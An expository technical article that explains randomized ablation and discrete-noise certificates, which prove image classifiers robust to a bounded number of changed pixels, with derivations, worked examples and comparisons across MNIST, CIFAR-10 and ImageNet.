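# Randomized ablation certificates against L0 pixel attacks

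## Few-pixel attacks and what a certificate promises

Randomized ablation is a method for classifying images. It gives each image a label and a whole number, with a proof that changing that many pixels or fewer cannot change the label, whatever colours the changed pixels take. Levine and Feizi (2019) proposed it in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* as a defence against attackers who tamper with a small part of an image.

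Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions fitted to labelled examples. The network computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and returns the class with the highest score. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still misclassify photographs that someone has altered on purpose. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) includes a 32×32-pixel picture of a dog. Changing the colour of one of its 1,024 pixels made a network label it a cat. Other one-pixel changes produced each of the other eight wrong labels, and the network's confidence was near 100% every time. The attack finds these changes by differential evolution, a search that needs only the network's output probabilities. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the pixel's position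 and three for its colour. The search keeps a population of 400 candidates, combines them into new ones, and replaces a candidate whenever its successor does better, for up to 100 rounds. The dog is an extreme case, but on ordinary test images from the same collection, a one-pixel change altered the label of 23% to 35% of the images, depending on the network.

### Counting what the attacker changed

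The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels at which they differ, however large each difference is. For images x and x′ with pixels numbered 1 to d,

‖x − x′‖₀ = the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ.

An attacker with a budget of ρ may submit any x′ whose L0 distance from x is at most ρ. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, and L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so limits on either allow an attacker to change every pixel as long as the changes are small. A sticker on a stop sign is close to an L0 attack, while a change of lighting shifts nearly every pixel a little and so far exceeds any realistic L0 budget.

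The size of an attack on a colour image depends on whether changes are counted by pixel or by channel. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so turning it from black to white changes one pixel but three channel values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its colours differs, because they see no meaningful attacker who could change one colour channel but not the others. In the earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack, each channel counts separately, so a fully recoloured pixel counts as three changes. Levine and Feizi count pixels, while Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), who present a rival method in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, count channels on large colour images.

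A guarantee against ρ changed pixels also covers any ρ changed channel values, and as many as 3ρ if they all fall in the same ρ pixels. But a guarantee against 2 changed channel values does not protect even one pixel, since recolouring a pixel can change three. This mismatch persists in current software. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, could not use the strong attack σ-zero on their colour network because σ-zero counts channel values and they count pixels.

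### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

An image's breaking point is the smallest number of changed pixels that alters its label. An attack that succeeds with 12 pixels shows that the breaking point is 12 or lower, while a proof that no change of 8 or fewer pixels works shows that it is 9 or higher. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded.

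Defences supported only by the failure of existing attacks have a poor record. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, one of them for L0 distance, and reached 100%. The same problem persists with pixel attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) covers two networks trained against an attack called sPGD. When allowed to change 20 pixels, sPGD left 75% to 84% of the test images correctly labelled. A random search, which tries pixel swaps at random and keeps those that help, left only 35% to 61%, so testing with sPGD alone would have greatly overstated the networks' robustness.

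A certificate proves that no attack within a given pixel budget can change a particular classifier's label for a particular image. This includes attacks nobody has invented yet. The certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who rotates the image or brightens all of it.

Certifying an image by checking every possible attack would take too long, even for small images. A handwritten digit from MNIST, the standard small test set, has 784 pixels, and there are about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 8 of them. At a billion sets per second, one image would take over a century, even if each set needed only one check. Each set needs many more because, with 256 shades of grey, 8 pixels can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values.

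Checking pixels one at a time can miss attacks that change several together. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) searched MNIST digits for single pixels that could flip the label by themselves, and found 47 in a picture of a 7 but only one in a picture of a 2. It also found pairs of pixels that flipped the label together although neither could do so alone.

More efficient exact methods, such as Deng and colleagues' program, bound the network's scores over many pixel sets at once and split up only the groups for which the bound doesn't prove robustness. On networks with at most 4,504 neurons, the program proved robustness to 5 changed pixels for 87% of the images that had no known attack of that size. On a network with about 35,000 neurons, they tried to prove robustness to only 3 changed pixels. Networks that classify large photographs are much bigger.

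### Smoothing by vote

Smoothing makes many randomized copies of the image, has the network label each one, and returns the most common label. If the randomness is strong enough, a slightly altered image produces nearly the same mixture of copies as the original, which limits how much the vote can shift. The proof relies on this randomness and requires no analysis of the network, so the network can be of any size or design.

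The first such guarantee came from research on privacy. A randomized computation on a database is differentially private if changing one row barely changes the probabilities of its outputs: no set of outputs may become more likely by more than a factor e^ε plus a small constant δ. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the rows. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network and averages the class scores over many runs. If the noise gives the privacy property for changes of a certain size, no change of that size can alter the label as long as

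top average score > e^(2ε) × runner-up's average score + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

For example, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a runner-up score of 0.20, the right-hand side is about 0.35, and any higher top score certifies the prediction. Lecuyer and colleagues applied this to a full-size ImageNet network, which no one had done before with a certified defence.

The bound was valid but loose, meaning that smoothed classifiers were more robust than it could show. Li, Chen and colleagues improved it in 2018 with tools from information theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then settled the matter for Gaussian noise and L2 distance. They add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and count votes instead of averaging scores. If the winning label takes a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, the label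 cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.64. They also proved the certificate tight: for any larger change there is some network with exactly those vote shares whose smoothed label flips, so nobody can enlarge R without knowing more about the network.

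An L2 guarantee protects poorly against few-pixel attacks, though. On a scale where each channel runs from 0 to 1, turning one colour pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of √3, or about 1.73. With σ = 0.5, certifying that distance requires the winning label to get more than 99.9% of the votes. At an L2 radius of 2.0, enough for one such pixel but not for two, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for 19% of ImageNet images. Defending against an attacker who can change a pixel by any amount calls for a randomization method whose guarantee does not depend on the size of the change.

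Dropping pixels has that property, and it first appeared as a defence without a proof. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained and tested networks on images with most of the pixels randomly deleted. With 90% of the pixels gone, a network labelled 83.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.9% for one trained and tested on whole images. They attacked the networks by changing 3% of the pixels, averaged the outputs over 10 random subsamples, and rejected inputs whose averaged output was too uncertain. At high drop rates the attack did little damage. This showed only that particular attacks had failed, which is the kind of evidence that had misled people about distillation.

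Two L0 certificates followed within the year. Lee and colleagues keep each pixel value with a fixed probability, otherwise replace it with a random other value, and prove a tight certificate for this scheme. Levine and Feizi instead hide pixels, and the network can tell which ones are missing. If each copy shows 45 of the 784 pixels in a digit and an attacker has changed one pixel, 94% of the copies do not show it. Those copies match copies of the original image, so the network must give them the same labels, and the attacker can influence only the other 6%.

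### Measuring a certified classifier

The base classifier is the network that labels a single random copy of the image. A label's vote share, p, is the probability that the base classifier assigns it to a random copy. If it labels 91% of all possible copies "7", the vote share of "7" is 0.91. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and an attacker may fool the base classifier on many individual copies without changing the smoothed classifier's output. There are too many copies to check them all, so in practice the vote shares are estimated from a random sample, which introduces a small, controlled chance of error.

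The certified radius of an image, ρ, is the largest number of changed pixels for which the smoothed label provably stays the same. A formula computes ρ from the vote share, and a larger share never gives a smaller radius. The smallest number of changed pixels that actually alters the label may be much larger than ρ. A radius of 0 means that the proof does not cover even one changed pixel.

Two measures summarise the certificates across a test set. Certified accuracy at ρ is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ρ. The median certified radius is the largest ρ at which certified accuracy is at least one half. Misclassified images stay in the total but count as having no certified radius, because a guarantee that a wrong label will not change does not help the user.

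If a classifier gets two of five images wrong and certifies the other three at radii of 1, 2 and 3, its certified accuracy is 60% at ρ = 1, 40% at ρ = 2 and 20% at ρ = 3, so its median certified radius is 1. Leaving out the two errors would raise the median to 2 and overstate the classifier's robustness. Counting errors lowers the median more when accuracy is low. When a classifier is right on 60% of the images, five sixths of its correct answers have a radius at least as large as the median, and when it is right on fewer than half, it has no median radius.

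Levine and Feizi evaluated their method on three standard datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Size | Pixels (d) | Channel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | greyscale handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28 | 784 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 150,528 |

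ImageNet photographs come in many sizes. Levine and Feizi's network takes them at 224 × 224, while Su and colleagues used 227 × 227. The same radius means different things on the three datasets. Eight pixels are 1% of an MNIST digit but less than 0.02% of an ImageNet photograph. A CIFAR-10 image has only slightly more pixels than an MNIST digit but shows a whole frog or truck, so each pixel carries more of the evidence for the label.

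## Deriving the guarantee from random pixel subsets

Let T be a set of k pixel positions, chosen from the d positions in an image x. The operation ABLATE(x, T) keeps the pixels of x at the positions in T and puts NULL everywhere else. NULL is a code of its own, distinct from every colour, black included. For a five-pixel black-and-white image,

ABLATE([0, 1, 1, 0, 1], {2, 4, 5}) = [NULL, 1, NULL, 0, 1].

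The copy has the same layout as the image, so the base classifier receives the position of every retained pixel.

Levine and Feizi draw T uniformly at random, which makes all sets of k positions equally likely. There are C(d, k) = d! / (k! (d − k)!) such sets. If f is the base classifier, the vote share of label i is

pᵢ(x) = Pr[ f(ABLATE(x, T)) = i ],

and the smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest vote share. For an MNIST digit with k = 45 there are about 4 × 10⁷³ sets. The proof uses exact vote shares, not the sampled estimates that replace them in practice.

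### Why a few changed pixels move few votes

Levine and Feizi's theorem concerns two images x and x′ that differ in at most ρ pixels. For every label i,

|pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

To prove it, let D be the set of positions at which the two images differ. A random set T either misses D entirely or hits it, meaning that it contains at least one changed position. The vote share of label i therefore splits into two parts:

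pᵢ(x) = Pr[ f(ABLATE(x, T)) = i and T misses D ] + Pr[ f(ABLATE(x, T)) = i and T hits D ].

The vote share on x′ splits in the same way. Now suppose that T misses D. The two images agree at every retained position, and both copies have NULL at every other position, so the copies are identical and f gives them the same label. The "misses D" part is then the same number for x and x′, and it cancels when one share is subtracted from the other:

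pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x) = Pr[ f(ABLATE(x′, T)) = i and T hits D ] − Pr[ f(ABLATE(x, T)) = i and T hits D ].

Each term on the right is between 0 and Pr[T hits D], so their difference is at most Pr[T hits D] in absolute value.

A set that misses D takes all k of its positions from the d − |D| unchanged ones, so C(d − |D|, k) of the C(d, k) possible sets miss D. The chance that a random set hits D is therefore 1 − C(d − |D|, k)/C(d, k). This chance grows with |D|, so it is highest when the attacker changes all ρ pixels in the budget, and it then equals Δ.

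The guarantee holds however extreme the new colours of the changed pixels are, because the proof does not depend on them. The proof requires only one thing of the network, that it give identical copies identical labels. It also requires T to be independent of the image and the colours of the hidden pixels to have no effect on the copy. If a program rescaled each image by its average brightness before hiding pixels, one changed pixel could alter every copy and the theorem would no longer apply.

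The same reasoning works for other kinds of randomness. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) applies it to additive noise, where no vote share can change by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of copies. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of copies. For ablation with exactly ρ changed pixels, it equals Δ.

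Δ is easiest to compute by asking about the changed pixels one at a time. A random copy hides one given pixel with probability 1 − k/d. If it does, the k retained positions all lie among the other d − 1, so it also hides another given pixel with probability 1 − k/(d − 1), and so on:

1 − Δ = (1 − k/d) × (1 − k/(d − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(d − ρ + 1)).

For a single changed pixel, Δ is simply k/d, the retained fraction.

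### From vote shares to a certificate

Suppose that the winning label on the clean image has vote share p. After an attack on ρ pixels it still has at least p − Δ. If

p − Δ > 0.5,

the label keeps an absolute majority and no other label can overtake it. Levine and Feizi modelled this majority condition on the Gaussian certificate of Cohen and colleagues.

A label can also win without a majority. Let p₁ be the top share and p₂ the runner-up's. The attack leaves the winner with at least p₁ − Δ, and lifts no other label above p₂ + Δ. The winner therefore stays ahead whenever

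p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ.

This gap condition has the same form as the one in Lecuyer and colleagues' work on differential privacy. The factor of 2 appears because a copy that switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes.

A five-pixel image with k = 2 has ten possible pairs of positions. A changed pixel is in four of them and absent from the other six, so Δ = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The majority condition requires a vote share above 0.9. Shares come in tenths, so all ten pairs must agree. The gap condition requires a gap above 0.8. A nine-to-one vote gives a gap of exactly 0.8, so this condition also requires a unanimous vote.

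Nine votes are too few. Suppose nine pairs vote "cat" and the pair {2, 3} votes "dog". If the attacker recolours pixel 1, the four pairs that contain it may all switch to "dog", which ties the vote at five each. If all ten pairs had voted "cat", the same attack would still leave "cat" ahead by six to four. With two changed pixels, seven of the ten pairs can switch, so Δ is 0.7 and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

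On a real digit the numbers are less harsh. With d = 784 and k = 45, the majority condition works out as follows:

| Changed pixels (ρ) | Δ | Vote share must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.799 |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| 9 | 0.414 | 0.914 |
| 10 | 0.448 | 0.948 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible |

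To certify a digit image against changes to any 8 pixels, the base classifier has to label more than 87.8% of all possible ablated copies correctly, although each copy keeps less than 6% of the image's pixels.

The gap condition never certifies less than the majority condition. The runner-up's share is at most 1 − p₁, so the gap is at least 2p₁ − 1, which exceeds 2Δ whenever p₁ − Δ exceeds 0.5. The two conditions coincide when one other label gets all the remaining votes, as always happens in a two-class problem. The gap condition certifies more when the remaining votes are spread across several labels. If "7" has 60% of the votes and no other digit has more than 10%, the majority condition requires Δ below 0.1 and certifies 1 pixel, while the gap condition requires Δ below 0.25 and certifies 4. If "7" has 45% and no other digit has more than 7%, the majority condition certifies nothing,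 while the gap condition requires Δ below 0.19 and certifies 3.

These figures assume exact shares. With sampled votes, the gap condition needs a lower bound for the winner and upper bounds for all its rivals that hold at the same time. Levine and Feizi warned that this could reduce precision when there are many classes, and they used the majority condition in their experiments. *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later compared the two approaches on 500 images from each dataset. Bounding the rivals separately, as the gap condition requires, raised certified accuracy at 5 pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet with k = 1,000. The gap condition therefore gave higher certified accuracy even with a thousand classes, where the loss of precision should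 matter most, at least with the 100,000 copies per image used in the comparison.

### The radius that no vote can pass

Because a vote share cannot exceed 1, both conditions fail for any base classifier once Δ reaches 0.5. The certified radius therefore has an upper limit that depends only on k and d.

Every factor in the product for 1 − Δ is at most 1 − k/d, so 1 − Δ is at most (1 − k/d)^ρ. A certificate needs 1 − Δ above one half, which requires

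ρ < ln 2 / (−ln(1 − k/d)).

When k/d is small, −ln(1 − k/d) is close to k/d, so the ceiling is about 0.69 × d/k. The same steps give an approximate radius for any vote share p above one half. The majority condition requires 1 − Δ to exceed 1.5 − p, so the radius is roughly (d/k) × ln(1 / (1.5 − p)). For p = 0.9 and k = 45 on MNIST, this gives 8.9, while the exact radius is 8.

Both shortcuts lean towards the optimistic side, since −ln(1 − k/d) is always a little larger than k/d and the later factors in the product are a little smaller than the first. The exact ceiling has to come from Δ itself. For k = 45 the approximation gives 12.1, but Δ is 0.480 at 11 pixels and 0.511 at 12, so 11 is the most that anyone can certify. At settings that Levine and Feizi used:

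| Dataset | k | Retained fraction | 0.69 × d/k | Exact ceiling (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 | 5.7% | 12.1 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 9.5 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 34.8 | 34 |

A better network can bring more images up to the ceiling, but only a smaller k can raise it, and a smaller k leaves the network fewer pixels to classify from. A classifier that keeps half the pixels or more cannot certify an image against even one changed pixel, because Δ for a single pixel is then at least 0.5.

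Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, found the same limit for graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. They hide each node's data independently with a fixed probability p instead of keeping exactly k nodes, so Δ = 1 − p^ρ. To certify a prediction against changes to 10 nodes, they need p above 0.933.

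For the same average number of retained items, hiding each item independently gives a slightly smaller Δ than keeping a fixed number. With ten nodes and one retained on average, Scholten and colleagues' scheme can certify against changes to at most 6 nodes, compared with 4 for Levine and Feizi's. That gain is partly offset because about 35% of the independently drawn copies hide all ten nodes. The difference between the schemes shrinks as the number of items grows. For an MNIST digit with an average of 45 retained pixels, both can certify against changes to at most 11 pixels.

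### A base classifier that attains the bound

Levine and Feizi proved that their certificate is valid but left open whether a better proof could certify a larger radius from the same votes. Jia and colleagues showed that no proof can do so for the top label.

The guarantee depends on how badly a classifier could behave, given its votes on the clean image. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) writes this as a minimisation over all classifiers that give a label the same share of votes on the clean image. The worst of these gives the label the smallest share on the changed image. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that this classifier gives the label to copies that are likely to come from the clean image and unlikely to come from the changed one.

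For ablation, Jia and colleagues sort the copies by where they can come from. With exactly ρ changed pixels the probabilities are:

| Copies | Chance of drawing one from the clean image | Chance of drawing one from the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-only: show at least one of the ρ pixels in its old colour | Δ | 0 |
| Changed-only: show at least one of the ρ pixels in its new colour | 0 | Δ |
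| Shared: hide all ρ pixels | 1 − Δ | 1 − Δ |

Each shared copy is equally likely to come from either image, so distinguishing among shared copies gains nothing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar either-or structure for random synonym replacement in text. Additive or discrete noise on images gives a range of likelihood ratios, and its certificates take more work to compute.

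A vote on a clean-only copy counts for the winner on the clean image but not after the attack, so the worst classifier puts as many of the winner's votes there as will fit, which is Δ of the winner's share. The remaining p₁ − Δ is on shared copies, which the attack doesn't change. The runner-up's votes are all on shared copies, so it keeps p₂ and gains Δ from the changed-only copies. Comparing the winner's p₁ − Δ with the runner-up's p₂ + Δ gives the gap condition again. The more powerful lemma therefore gives the same bound that Levine and Feizi got by counting.

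Take a digit for which "7" has 87% of the votes and "1" the other 13%, with k = 45. The majority condition certifies 7 pixels, because it needs 84.0% for 7 and 87.8% for 8. Could a better proof stretch this to 8? Pick any eight positions and a new colour for each, and define a base classifier as follows:

- A copy that shows any of the eight pixels in its old colour gets the label "7".
- A copy that shows any of them in its new colour gets the label "1".
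- Of the copies that hide all eight, enough get the label "7" to bring its total on the clean image to 87%, and the others get "1".

On the clean image, "7" gets 37.8% of all votes from copies that show at least one of the eight pixels, and 49.2% from copies that hide all eight. The attack moves the 37.8% to "1", which rises from 13.0% to 50.8%, and the smoothed label flips. Since this classifier is consistent with the clean vote shares, those shares alone are not enough to certify 8 pixels.

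The ceiling is also a real limit. Suppose a base classifier answers "7" on every copy of the clean digit, but "1" whenever a copy shows one of twelve pixels in an altered colour. The vote on the clean image is unanimous, yet changing those twelve pixels gives "1" a share of 51.1%. This explains why, as Scholten and colleagues observe in the message-interception paper, certificates built on the Neyman–Pearson lemma can give a unanimous vote an infinite radius, while ablation certificates have a fixed maximum. The difference comes from the type of randomization rather than the lemma, since Jia and colleagues applied the lemma to ablation and got the same ceiling. Gaussian noise can turn either image into any copy, so a truly unanimous vote on one image determines the vote on the other. Ablation produces some copies that only the changed image can yield, and the votes on the clean image contain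 no information about those.

Jia and colleagues count a tie as a failure, so "tight" means that one more pixel can produce at least a tie. Their radius can in principle be larger than Levine and Feizi's because of rounding. Every vote share is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, k). In the five-pixel example, a share shown to be at least 0.81 must therefore be at least 0.9. On MNIST with k = 45, however, the steps are so small that rounding changes the share in the 74th decimal place. Jia and colleagues found negligible differences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and didn't report them separately. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) calls their certificate tighter than the original. This is true of the formula, but it makes no practical difference for the top label.

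Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the base classifier. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) separates an information-limited setting, in which only the total vote probabilities are available, from a full-information setting that also uses how the votes are distributed. A certificate that is tight in the first setting can still be improved in the second, provided the extra information is sound.

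*MaskPure* (2024), a text defence that masks words and fills the gaps again, shows how this can go wrong. Its certificate multiplies Δ by a factor β, the winner's share of the votes among copies that show a changed word. This factor is reasonable because a label can't lose votes it never had. But nobody knows in advance which words an attacker will change, so MaskPure approximates β by the overall vote share. For the eight-pixel attack on the contrived digit classifier above, the true β is 1, but this approximation gives 0.87. The largest possible loss would then be 0.87 × 37.8%, or 32.9%, so "7" would appear to keep 54.1% of the votes and would get a certificate for 8 pixels, even though the attack succeeds.

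### Keeping a label among the top few

Many services return several likely labels, and a user may only need the right one to be among them. Jia and colleagues ask how many pixels an attacker can change before a given label might drop out of the top m, where m is the number of labels returned.

A label drops out only if m rivals catch up with it. Levine and Feizi's theorem allows each rival to gain up to Δ, but applying it to every rival separately is too generous to the attacker, since each changed copy has only one vote to give. The rivals must share a total gain of Δ. Jia and colleagues therefore bound groups of labels together. Take the m strongest rivals on the clean image, and let Sₜ be the combined share of the t weakest among them. After the attack those t labels hold at most Sₜ + Δ between them, and the lowest of them can't be above their average. The label, with share p on the clean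 image, stays on the list if

p − Δ > (Sₜ + Δ) / t for at least one t from 1 to m.

With m = 1 this is the gap condition.

Suppose a classifier with k = 45 gives a digit 50% for "7", 20% for "1", 10% for "9", 5% for "4", and 2.5% for each of the six other labels. The gap between "7" and "1" is 0.30, so Δ must stay below 0.15, and the certified radius for first place is 2 pixels. To push "7" out of the top three, the attacker has to raise "1", "9" and "4" together. Their combined share is 35%, so with t = 3 the condition becomes 0.5 − Δ > (0.35 + Δ)/3, or Δ < 0.2875, which gives a certified radius of 5 pixels for the top three. Bounding each rival separately, using only t = 1, would certify 4.

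The ceiling on certifiable pixels rises as well. If the vote starts out unanimous, an attacker must split Δ equally among three rival classes to bring them all level with the label, so a top-3 certificate is possible as long as Δ is below 0.75. For k = 45 on MNIST, that allows up to 23 pixels, about twice the ceiling for a top-1 certificate.

Jia and colleagues' tightness proof is slightly weaker for a longer list of labels than for the top label alone. For the top label, the worst classifier assigns every changed-only copy to one rival. For a longer list, it must divide the copies so that several rivals reach the same level, but an even split isn't always possible. Seven copies, for example, cannot be divided equally between two labels. The proof therefore allows for a rival that falls short by up to one copy. Changing one more pixel gives the attacker at least one more copy, which covers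 the shortfall. If the formula gives a radius of r, the proof rules out any certificate for r + 2 pixels but not one for r + 1, so the stated radius may be one pixel short of the best possible. This is why the paper's title says "almost tight".

On ImageNet, with k = 1,000 and an attacker who changes 5 pixels, Jia and colleagues certified the correct label within the top three for 69.2% of their 500 test photographs and in first place for 60.8%. They compared this with an earlier top-several certificate for Gaussian noise, which reached only 9.0% when its L2 radius was converted into pixels at a distance of √3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and 5 changed pixels, the top-three figure was 78.0%, compared with 63.6% for first place and 0.4% for Gaussian noise.

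Neither proof requires the input to be an image. Jia and colleagues also ran the method on ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D objects stored as point clouds, and showed the base classifier only 16 points at a time. With 10 modified points, certified accuracy was 77.9% for the top label and 90.1% for the top three. With 50 modified points, it was 57.0% and 77.5%.

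## Replacing pixels by random values and the tight certificate for it

Ablation leaves gaps that the base classifier can see. Discrete noise, the scheme of Lee and colleagues, fills each gap with a random value and leaves no mark. Every value in the image stays as it is with probability κ, which Lee and colleagues write as α. Otherwise one of the K other possible values takes its place, and all K are equally likely. Any particular wrong value therefore appears with probability

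β = (1 − κ)/K.

For a colour channel with 256 levels, K is 255. For a pixel that is either black or white, K is 1.

A reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper explained the scheme with letters instead of pixels. With κ = 0.8, "quickbrownfox" might become "qufckbvownfox". A reader can guess which letters are wrong, but nothing in the string marks them, just as nothing in a noisy image marks the replaced pixels for the base classifier.

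The noise acts on each value separately, so the three channels of a pixel in a colour photograph change independently. Here ρ is the number of changed values and d is the total number of values in the image, which is 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph.

### The worst classifier for a given vote share

Suppose an attacker turns an image x into x′ by changing ρ values, and the winning label has vote share p on x. As before, the certificate requires that every base classifier that gives the label vote share p on x also gives it a share above one half on x′.

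For ablation, Jia and colleagues solved this problem with three kinds of copies. Discrete noise is less clear-cut, because every copy can come from either image, only with different probabilities. For a copy z, let

η(z) = Pr[x produces z] / Pr[x′ produces z].

A vote on a copy with a high η counts for much on the clean image and for little on the changed one. The worst classifier therefore gives the label to the copies with the highest η. Lee and colleagues construct it as follows:

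1. Group the copies into regions in which η is constant.
2. Sort the regions from the highest η to the lowest.
3. Give the label to whole regions in that order until its share on the clean image reaches p. The last region usually doesn't fit, so give the label to only a fraction of it.
4. Add up the probability that x′ produces a copy with the label.

No other classifier with the same total p gives the label a smaller share of the votes on the changed image x′. In a region with ratio η, votes that make up a share s on the clean image make up a share s/η on x′. Any other classifier with the same p has to move some votes from a region early in the list to a later one, where η is lower, and this can only raise the label's share on x′.

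The lowest possible share on x′ depends on how many values differ, but not on where they are or what the old and new values were. It rises steadily with p. Each ρ therefore has a single threshold for all images of the same size, which is the p at which the lowest share is one half. An image's certified radius is the largest ρ whose threshold is below the image's vote share.

### One changed value, worked twice

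Take values with 256 levels and κ = 0.1, so that β = 0.9/255, or about 0.00353. If the attacker changes one value, only that position distinguishes the two images:

| The copy shows | Probability from the clean image | Probability from the changed image |
|---|---|---|
| the old value | 0.10000 | 0.00353 |
| some third value | 0.89647 | 0.89647 |
| the new value | 0.00353 | 0.10000 |

The worst classifier first assigns the label to all copies that show the old value, which gives the label a share of 0.1 on the clean image and 0.00353 on the changed one. It then assigns the label to copies that show a third value, which are equally likely for both images (η = 1). Raising the label's share on the changed image to one half takes another 0.49647 from these copies. The threshold is therefore 0.1 + 0.49647, or about 0.596, slightly below the 0.6 required for ablation that retains a tenth of the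 values.

If pixels are black and white, with κ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, there is no third value. Copies with the old colour give the label a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.2 on the changed one. The remaining 0.3 needed to reach 0.5 on the changed image must come from copies with the new colour, which are four times as likely under the changed image as under the clean one. These copies add only 0.3/4 = 0.075 on the clean image, so the threshold is 0.8 + 0.075 = 0.875.

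One classifier that attains this threshold answers "7" whenever the pixel has its old colour, and also on a random 37.5% of the copies in which the pixel has its new colour. On the clean image, "7" gets 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.875 of the votes. On the changed image, it gets 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is a tie.

Discrete noise, like Gaussian noise, can turn either image into any copy. The threshold therefore stays below 1 for every ρ, and there is no fixed ceiling like the one for ablation. In practice, as ρ grows, the threshold soon gets too close to 1 to be useful. Lee and colleagues estimate vote shares from 100,000 random copies at 99.9% confidence, so even if every copy gets the same vote, they can only show that the share is at least about 0.99993.

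### From four days to a few milliseconds

When more values are changed, the hard part is listing the regions. Lee and colleagues describe a copy by u, the number of values in which it differs from x, and v, the number in which it differs from x′. The clean image x produces the copy with probability κ^(d−u) × β^u, and the changed image x′ produces it with probability κ^(d−v) × β^v. All copies with the same u and v therefore belong in one region, and there are at most (d + 1)² regions.

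The region's total probability also depends on how many copies it contains. That number is the sum over i of

[(K − 1)^j × ρ! / ((u − i − j)! (v − i − j)! j!)] × [K^i × (d − ρ)! / ((d − ρ − i)! i!)],

where j = u + v − 2i − ρ. Here i is the number of replaced values among the d − ρ positions where the images agree, and j is the number of attacked positions where the copy shows a third value. The remaining factorials count the attacked positions that show the new value or the old one.

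On ImageNet, (d + 1)² is about 23 billion. The actual number of regions is much smaller at small radii, since u and v can't differ by more than ρ, but the calculation still takes a lot of computation. Some of the probabilities have more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point, which makes them too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. Their logarithms would fit, but the rounding errors have no known bound, so the resulting certificate wouldn't be proven. Lee and colleagues instead choose κ as a whole percentage, scale all the probabilities up to integers, and compute with integers of any length. They then round the threshold upwards at the twentieth decimal place, so that the remaining error can only make the certificate stricter.

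Computing the threshold for each choice of κ and ρ takes less than a second on MNIST and about four days on ImageNet. Each threshold applies to any network and to all images of the same size. Different settings can run in parallel, but five values of κ at seven radii would still take about 140 days of computing on ImageNet.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, get the same thresholds in milliseconds. At a position where x and x′ agree, the noise treats the two images identically. Its probability appears both above and below the line in η and cancels, so only the ρ attacked positions matter. Suppose the copy shows the old value at a of them, the new value at b, and a third value at the rest. Then

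η = (κ/β)^(a − b).

Copies with the same a − b have the same η and can share a region. Since a − b ranges from −ρ to ρ, there are 2ρ + 1 regions regardless of image size. For example, there are 15 regions when seven values are changed. For black-and-white pixels, a + b always equals ρ, so there are only ρ + 1 regions.

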